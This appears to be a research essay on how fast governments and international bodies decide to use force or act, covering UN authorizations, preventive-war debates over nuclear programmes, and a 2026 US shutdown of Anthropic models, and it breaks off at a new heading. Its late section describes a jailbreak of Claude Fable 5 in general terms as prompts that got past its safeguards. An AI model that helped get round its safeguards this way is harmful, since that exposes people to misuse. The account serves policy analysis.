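The Council acted much faster over Libya. Protests against Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, began in Benghazi on 15 February 2011. The Council condemned the violence on the 22nd and imposed an arms embargo on the 26th. In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) count six days between the start of armed conflict and the Council's first formal meeting on it.

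On 17 March, with Gaddafi's troops approaching Benghazi, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. French, British and American forces attacked two days later. They could start so soon because they had ships and air bases nearby and didn't plan to send an army. The Arab League had also asked for a no-fly zone on 12 March, which made a Russian or Chinese veto harder to defend. (NATO took until the end of March to assume command of the whole operation, because its members disagreed about who should run it.)

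Russia and China came to regret letting the resolution through. The coalition kept bombing until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, which both countries thought went far beyond protecting civilians. In October they vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters.

### Why permission takes longer than a declaration

| Crisis, with the date from which the times run | First declaration | Permission | Start of action |
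|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Same day | 119 days | 168 days |
| Kosovo, end of February 1998 | About a week | 7½ months | Nearly 13 months |
| Kosovo after Račak, 15 January 1999 | 2 days | 15 days | 68 days |
| Article 5, 11 September 2001 | 1 day | 21 days (confirmation only) | 28 days (NATO aircraft) |
| Libya, 15 February 2011 | 7 days | 30 days | 32 days |

A declaration commits no soldiers or money, and a parliament rarely has to approve it. The Organization of American States could back the Cuban blockade in a day for much the same reasons.

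Governments take permission to use force especially seriously, and any government that can block it can use that power to bargain. No permanent member was determined to protect Iraq in 1990 or Gaddafi in 2011, so the Council could approve both wars. Russia was determined to protect Yugoslavia during the Kosovo crisis, and the NATO allies spent months deciding whether to act without the Council.

The other two causes of delay, moving forces and giving the adversary a deadline, might matter less in an AI crisis. A cyberattack or a limited air strike on data centres wouldn't need half a million soldiers. A coalition might also give no warning, because a rival given 47 days, as Iraq was, could scatter or hide its computers. But without a warning, the rival would have no chance to back down, as Milošević did in October 1998. Even without these two delays, governments would still have to agree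 among themselves, which took about a month over both Kuwait and Libya.

### Times across many crises

Famous cases may be unusually fast or slow, so larger samples are useful. Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, timed 70 peace operations that four regional organizations launched between 1991 and 2009. She measured from the UN resolution or the host government's request to the day the operation began on the ground. The African Union took 3.8 months on average, the Organization of American States 4.3, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe 4.5 and the European Union 6.2.

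Hardt also interviewed 50 ambassadors, and attributes the differences largely to personal trust. African Union ambassadors talked outside formal meetings most often. EU ambassadors did so least, and had the most formal meetings. The trust explanation is plausible, but four organizations are too few to rule out others. A review in The Global Observatory objects that Hardt doesn't control for the kind of operation, although ambassadors probably find it easier to approve a few civilian advisers than an armed force. An attack on an unwilling rival would presumably be harder to approve than either.

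After an international body approves an operation, its members may still have to approve their own part in it. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) covers 28 UN peacekeeping missions between 1991 and 2015. The median time from the Security Council's decision to the arrival of troops ranged from one month to over a year across missions. Other things being equal, requiring parliamentary approval raised a country's median time from four months to six. Before the Netherlands sent troops to Mali, its parliament heard testimony from the UN mission's head and military commander and from a senior official from UN headquarters.

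The Council can take years to begin discussing a conflict. Binder and Golub followed 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016. Fewer than 30% reached the Council's agenda. The average wait was just over three years, but the true average is longer because this figure treats conflicts still waiting at the end of 2016 as if they had reached the agenda then.

Some conflicts waited longer because permanent members had interests in them. Binder and Golub estimate that the chance of a conflict reaching the Security Council's agenda at any given moment, if it isn't there already, is 80% lower when a permanent member borders the country. If that chance stays constant over time, the average wait is five times as long. Permanent members have this effect even though they can't veto the agenda.

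*Selective attention*, which covers 1989 to 2019, finds that a conflict is more likely to reach the Council's agenda when members have divergent interests in it. Binder and Golub had found that the Council was slower when its members disagreed more, but they measured disagreement by members' votes on all subjects in the UN General Assembly. Both results could be true, because countries with little in common may take longer to arrange a meeting, while a dispute over a particular war gives some of them a reason to demand one.

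None of these samples consists of decisions to attack another state. Methods for comparing organizations' speed are new. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes measuring separately how long an organization takes to recognize a crisis, decide on a response and implement it, and applies this method to the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

### When the rival has a veto

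China and the United States can each veto any Council resolution authorizing force. In a contest between them over AI, the Council therefore couldn't approve an attack on either one, however strong the evidence or long the lead. The two governments would have to agree before the Council could act, and they have only begun to talk about AI. China is unlikely to repeat the Soviet boycott that let the Council back South Korea in 1950.

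The veto also protects a country that attacks without the Council's permission. On 24 March 1999, Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, told the Council that his country was profoundly outraged by NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia (United Nations, 1999). Two days later, Russia, China and Namibia voted for a resolution demanding that the bombing stop, and the other 12 members voted against it (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, 1999). Even if the resolution had received the nine votes it needed, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it.

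Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a closer parallel, because the rival was itself a permanent member. Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion the next day. On 27 February the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which Russia couldn't veto. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, and Russia ignored this one.

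Countries that can't get a decision from a standing organization sometimes form a coalition for a single task. The World's *Trust process part II* (2023) describes research on these coalitions, which form at short notice and often dissolve after the crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and several other governments took four days to block Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves, although all 27 EU members had to agree. These governments had been preparing sanctions for months because US intelligence had seen the Russian army gathering.

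A coalition can leave out governments that object, unless it needs something from them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Any coalition that wanted to cut off a rival's chip production would need the Dutch government's agreement, so the Netherlands would have something close to a veto.

Allies are also more cautious when the rival can retaliate. Iraq, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Libya had no nuclear weapons. When Russia, which had thousands, invaded Ukraine, Ukraine's allies sent weapons and imposed sanctions but didn't fight. Ukraine asked NATO for a no-fly zone like the one over Libya. NATO refused on 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion, because enforcing it would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft.

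## How long did states take to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme?

Ukraine's allies were cautious partly because Russia already had nuclear weapons. A government that attacks before its rival has the bomb runs a smaller risk, and several have considered doing so since 1945. Their debates are the closest historical parallel to the argument about AI, because a country that was ahead had to decide whether to use force before a rival caught up. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or, later, China to stop them from building atomic bombs. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

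### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted just over four years. During that time, some American officers and officials favoured *preventive war*, which means attacking a country to stop it from becoming more dangerous, even though it isn't about to attack.

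Preventive war came closest to official US policy in December 1947. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini argued that only offensive measures could reliably stop a surprise atomic attack, and that the United States should revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that it would mean a new law making it the president's duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Congress would in effect have approved the strike in advance.

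President Truman never adopted the proposal. He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile distrusts this account because Truman wrote it after deterrence had become accepted doctrine, whereas the war plans of the 1940s aimed at winning. But the government's conduct at the time fits the memoirs. When General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the air force removed him from his post.

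An American attack on the Soviet Union might not have worked. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the committee did not expect these attacks to defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

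*NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper from April 1950, argued against preventive war. It expected that the Soviet Union would fight on after an American atomic attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many Europeans would doubt the war was just. It made an exception for striking first when a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin.

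American leaders also had less time than they thought. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that on 1 July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one 14 months later, on 29 August 1949. The CIA had repeated its 1953 estimate five days before the test.

The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. They gave too little weight to reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany, which was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal. According to Foreign Policy, Truman received the first sign of the test, a report of unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific, on 9 September, eleven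 days after the monopoly had ended.

### The debate over China, 1963–1964

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the CIA's director that President Kennedy would find a Chinese atomic bomb intolerable, and that the United States should be prepared to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the debate that followed. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, so Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, had 21 months to decide whether to attack.

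The Joint Chiefs took about two months to answer the Pentagon's first request for options against China's nuclear programme. Their April 1963 list included sabotage, a blockade, air strikes on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even Curtis LeMay, who had pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba six months earlier, called open force against China unrealistic in his covering note, because China might retaliate and the United States would have trouble justifying the attack. He thought Soviet cooperation could lead to a quick Chinese surrender rather than escalation.

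The Americans therefore approached the Soviets. Bundy raised the matter with Ambassador Dobrynin in May, and in July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

Kennedy kept looking for a way to attack China's nuclear programme without the Soviets. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who didn't want another Bay of Pigs, asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men so deep into China without losing the planes. Kennedy was killed in November, and the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in mid-December, four and a half months after a Pentagon official had asked for it.

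In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed civilian study of whether attacking China's nuclear programme was worthwhile. He had argued in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China couldn't strike back. He thought an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years and remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb. But it might miss sites that American intelligence hadn't found, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases.

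On 15 September 1964 Bundy, McCone, McNamara and Rusk agreed that it would be better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to attack it alone and without provocation. President Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. He was willing to approach the Soviets once more, but Dobrynin told Bundy ten days later that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China carried out its test three weeks later.

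By the time President Johnson decided, bombing the factories could no longer have prevented the first test. The plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and workers had assembled a complete device on 19 August. The CIA didn't know this. It expected China to use plutonium from a reactor that it wrongly believed was at Baotou, and in late August it forecast that the test would come after the end of the year. Robert Johnson thought Taiwanese saboteurs could conceivably destroy the Baotou plant, but that would have left Lanzhou untouched.

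China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the aggression Kennedy had feared didn't follow. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's programme would have done far more harm than good. Restraint also had harmful consequences, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan built its own bombs in response.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel considered attacking Iraq's nuclear programme for about four years before it did so. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977, and that Iran declined. The main target was Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France was supplying. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor but did little damage.

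Time's *Attack* describes the debate among Prime Minister Menachem Begin's ministers in 1980. An intelligence report warned that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. Several ministers, including the deputy prime minister, opposed a raid because it would hurt relations with the United States. Begin and the others who favoured the raid won, and the plan had official approval by October.

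Begin then postponed the raid several times. In May 1981 an opposition politician learned of the plan, and new intelligence suggested that Iraq could start the reactor as early as the first week of July, Time reports. Bombing a running reactor might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so the start-up date was in effect a deadline. Begin gave the order on 5 June, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor two days later. More than seven months had passed since the plan was approved, and the pilots had used the time to rehearse.

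The United States had no part in the decision. Carter's officials had discussed the reactor with Israel, but the talks lapsed after December 1980, as Reagan prepared to take office. In a cable two days after the raid, the U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv (1981) suggested that nobody may have told the new administration about the talks, and that Washington's silence may have contributed to Israel's decision to strike. The raid took the White House completely by surprise, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*.

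People still disagree about what the raid achieved. Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* reported that week that Israelis believed it had set Iraq back at least three years. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes American documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger, and that the attack encouraged Saddam Hussein to try harder. Iraq spent the 1980s secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear facilities because it didn't know where they were or that they existed.

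### Syria, 2007

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They showed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel took the evidence to Washington in April, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site.

American intelligence agencies agreed that the building was a reactor, but they had much less confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium. In July, after about three months of debate among his advisers, Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy. He later wrote, in a passage Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could have destroyed the target easily but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would have caused "severe blowback".

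Olmert decided to act alone. Israel's security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September, and aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight, six months after Israel had obtained the photographs. Syria did not retaliate, which Israel made easier by saying nothing in public. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

### Iran: sabotage, then bombing

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in August 2002, nearly 23 years before anyone bombed it. In the meantime, Iran's opponents tried sanctions, negotiation, assassination and sabotage.

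The best-known act of sabotage was the computer worm Stuxnet, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel. Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. Stuxnet infected the controllers that set their speed and changed it so that the machines wore out or broke, while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Work on the operation reportedly began in 2006, and Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. Some American officials thought the operation had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but outside experts were more sceptical because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

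Sabotage avoided a public decision to go to war, but it took years to carry out. The attackers had to learn exactly which equipment Natanz used, test the Stuxnet worm and get it into a plant that had no internet connection. Faster authorization would therefore have made little difference.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. By 2024 American officials thought it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a week or two, compared with about a year under the agreement.

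Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, later said that in November 2024 he had ordered preparations for an attack on Iran. Trump gave Iran about 60 days to reach a deal and began new talks on 12 April 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join in, and two days later he sent bombers against Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow without asking Congress. He decided quickly, but Pentagon specialists had been studying Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain, since 2009, and the air force already had a bomb designed for such targets.

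The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years, although an early intelligence assessment had put the delay at only a few months. International inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The 2026 war with Iran began just over eight months after the first American strikes. During that war, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a consequence of bombing its nuclear sites that Fuhrmann had named as possible years earlier.

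### When do states attack?

These famous cases may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Their data cover every case they could find between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but dropped.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme when they think the rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. The two main predictors are a history of violent conflict between the countries and an authoritarian government in the target country. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers reproduced these figures in 2020 using the original data and code.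 The strikes on Syria and Iran took place after the period studied and fit both patterns.

The study found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation generally deters attacks, which seems to conflict with the records of particular decisions. LeMay and Robert Johnson worried about Chinese retaliation, and Bush worried about blowback. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant but called off the strike at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation abroad.

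Both findings could be right. Leaders may count the costs in every case but accept them when the threat seems great enough. The size of the threat would then predict attacks better than the costs do. The retaliation a leader expected is also hard to measure, and a dataset can't include cases in which attacking was so obviously dangerous that nobody seriously proposed it.

### Too slow, or unwilling?

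A government can miss its chance to attack because it decides too slowly or because it doesn't want to attack. In the first case, the records should show that its leaders wanted to attack but were still waiting for approval when time ran out. In the second, the records should show that its leaders rejected an attack they could still have carried out, and rejected it again when they had more time.

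| Decision | Time taken | Time left at the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on China | 20 months, January 1963 to September 1964 | 1 month until the first test | Refused |
| Israel on Iraq | About 3 years, 1977 to October 1980 | About 8 months until the expected start-up | Attacked after 7 months |
| United States on Syria | 3 months, April to July 2007 | At least 2 months | Refused |
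| Israel on Syria | 6 months, March to September 2007 | Uncertain, as start-up seemed close | Attacked the same night |
| Israel on Iran | Nearly 23 years after Natanz became public | No clear deadline | Attacked |

Truman isn't in the table because he never made a formal decision. The proposal to redefine aggression was ready 20 months before the Soviet test, which left him ample time to order a study or ask Congress for a law. After the test, *NSC 68* also rejected preventive war, although the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. This record fits Gwern's view that an attack on Moscow was never going to happen.

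The American decision on China looks late in the table, but more time didn't change it. China still had no way of delivering a bomb to the United States after October 1964. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded strikes on the mainland, and George Rathjens, an American arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had undervalued the benefits of destroying the programme. President Johnson also appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, which considered the use of force but left it out of its January 1965 recommendations.

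There is some evidence that the government moved slowly under Kennedy. He seems to have been more willing to attack than Johnson was, but the bombing plan was finished only after his death, and the first thorough study of an attack came 15 months after Bundy had passed on Kennedy's views. A faster government could have given him both. But he knew by July 1963 that the Soviets wouldn't help, and he did not order an attack in the four months before he died. Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what he would have done.

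Poor intelligence may also have encouraged delay. Officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had little reason to decide in 1948 whether to wage preventive war. In the terms used for AI, this was a failure of recognition, which faster approval wouldn't have corrected.

A president who doesn't want to attack can also delay the decision by asking for another study, consulting an ally who is likely to say no, or waiting until after an election. (Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace in September 1964.) The documents don't always show whether a president was stalling or honestly deliberating. If he was stalling, faster committees would only have brought the refusal sooner.

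Israel is an example of a government that was willing to attack. Its leaders approved the raid on Osirak long before the reactor was due to start up, then waited until the start-up was so close that they had little choice. On the whole, the records suggest that the United States passed up its chances to attack mainly because its leaders thought an attack was wrong, too dangerous or unlikely to work.

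### How AI differs

Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, so a single raid could stop their progress for a time. Iran had several, and the results of bombing them were less certain. Satellites can find the largest AI data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but bombing one would not destroy copies of its models stored elsewhere.

A strike could still slow the training of new models, because China is short of chips and export controls make lost ones hard to replace. Bombing would therefore be better at delaying a rival's next model than at depriving it of one it has already trained. Even then, the rival would keep its researchers and its code, as Iraq kept its scientists after the 1981 strike on its reactor.

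States have much less time to decide in the case of AI. China took nearly ten years to test a bomb after Mao Zedong ordered the programme in January 1955, whereas Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The Joint Chiefs' plan for bombing China would have taken up more than half of those seven months. Delaying the rival also matters more when the lead is short, since a strike that set the rival back a year would more than double a seven-month lead.

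Begin had a deadline in 1981 because a reactor is either running or not. AI systems improve gradually, so a government could always argue that the dangerous model is still one generation away. The lack of an agreed threshold would make it easier for an unwilling leader to wait and might lead a frightened one to attack too early.

The most important difference may be that the leading rivals in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. The nearest precedent for a strike on a nuclear-armed great power is from August 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, when the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities during fighting on their border but didn't attack them.

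## How fast have governments acted on advanced AI?

No government has openly attacked another country's AI programme, but governments have acted on AI in other ways, taking from about a day to more than five years. In the fastest case, in June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Rules for companies and talks between rival states took far longer.

### Friday, 12 June 2026

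Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the government heard about it almost by accident. On Thursday the 11th, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott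 Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because hackers might use it against banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

The table draws mainly on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies also call senior officials |
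| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, imposed *export controls*, which require a company to get a government licence before it supplies a sensitive technology to foreigners. Without a licence, no foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

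The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. The official says the government tried persuasion first and failed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the warning that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. If that is right, officials chose their action before asking for the company's side. In both accounts, about a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown.

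### When the response really began

Officials were already worried about Mythos when Jassy called. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. It had learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use an earlier version of the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe the organisation as a South Korean telecommunications company. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. (A source close to Anthropic says that it cut the company off quickly when the government asked.)

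The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. So when Jassy called, the people he reached already had a legal tool in mind, and some of them already wanted to use it. President Kennedy had a similar advantage in October 1962, when his air force already had target folders for most of Cuba.

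The total response time therefore depends on what counts as the first sign. The government took one day from Jassy's call, about two weeks from the first threat of export controls, and 66 days from 7 April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. One day is a fair estimate of how fast a government can react to new evidence of a danger it already accepts, but 66 days is a better guide for a danger it hasn't faced before.

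### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official told Axios that no other company's model was a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

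Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said officials had only described a jailbreak verbally, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known. The company added that outside testers and the US and British governments had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release.

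Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

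Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government had overreacted to it. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains how both sides could accept the same facts and still disagree. A government can ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, in which case Anthropic's tests are very strong evidence against the order. Or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the second approach, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier and quicker to administer, because officials don't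 need to know what every other model can do. Officials with one day to decide will probably be drawn to it.

On the published evidence, the order prevented little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Officials may have had secret evidence about Chinese access that would better justify the order.

### Doubts about the law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, whereas the government would normally have to publish a draft and take comments before a general rule took effect. The department had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

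Export law probably doesn't cover what Anthropic sells. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send requests over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that those rules don't cover. The government could reply that foreigners might use the answers to copy the model by distillation. But the rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

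The letter also applied a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, to foreigners from every country. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to justify this. They also asked whether he had skipped the consultation between departments that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

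Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but unsettled. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

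These doubts didn't slow the government. Anthropic obeyed the order within five hours and argued afterwards, and the lawsuit was filed only a week before the controls ended. The government could act quickly partly because officials didn't have to prove the order was legal before issuing it.

### Eighteen days to undo it

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday the 14th, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The government also had not published a standard for which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify a ban. The four House members asked what the criteria were for lifting the controls and who would decide.

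On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress" in the daily talks. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

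The government could argue that the ban worked because it got a fix and several useful promises, but it might have got them without the ban. Anthropic says it had already worked with officials for weeks on the new policy for testing models, and the fix covered a technique that Anthropic considered harmless.

Lifting the order took 18 times as long as imposing it. Officials could withdraw the model on a suspicion, but to restore it they had to agree on what would make it safe, so they did much of their deliberating after they had acted. That is tolerable when an action is reversible, but this one still did harm. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a nation dependent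 on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Allies who have been cut off this way may be less willing to help if the government later needs them to act against a dangerous AI project.

### Eight weeks to a voluntary rule

The government also began working on a general policy after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By late May the White House had a draft executive order and had invited AI executives to the signing. President Trump withdrew it hours before the ceremony because he was worried about slowing American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. He signed an order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical, though the final one reportedly cut the time for government testing from 90 days to 30.

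The order asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Another Just Security article argues that the president could not have made the tests compulsory without an existing law that gave him the power or a new one from Congress, and that courts would have blocked the attempt at once. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence.

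The details of the testing framework took about two more months. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but wouldn't publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. The process took about four months from the first announcement to the finished framework, and taking part is still officially voluntary.

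The government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell between the order and the rule. OpenAI had planned a general release on 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the model to a few trusted partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, then examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

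Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and make their own release decisions. That denial is hard to reconcile with the previous month's events. OpenAI went along with this process two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models, and said publicly that it didn't want the process to become the norm. A request needs no legal authority, so it can be as quick as an order, provided the company believes an order might follow.

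### Five years to European enforcement

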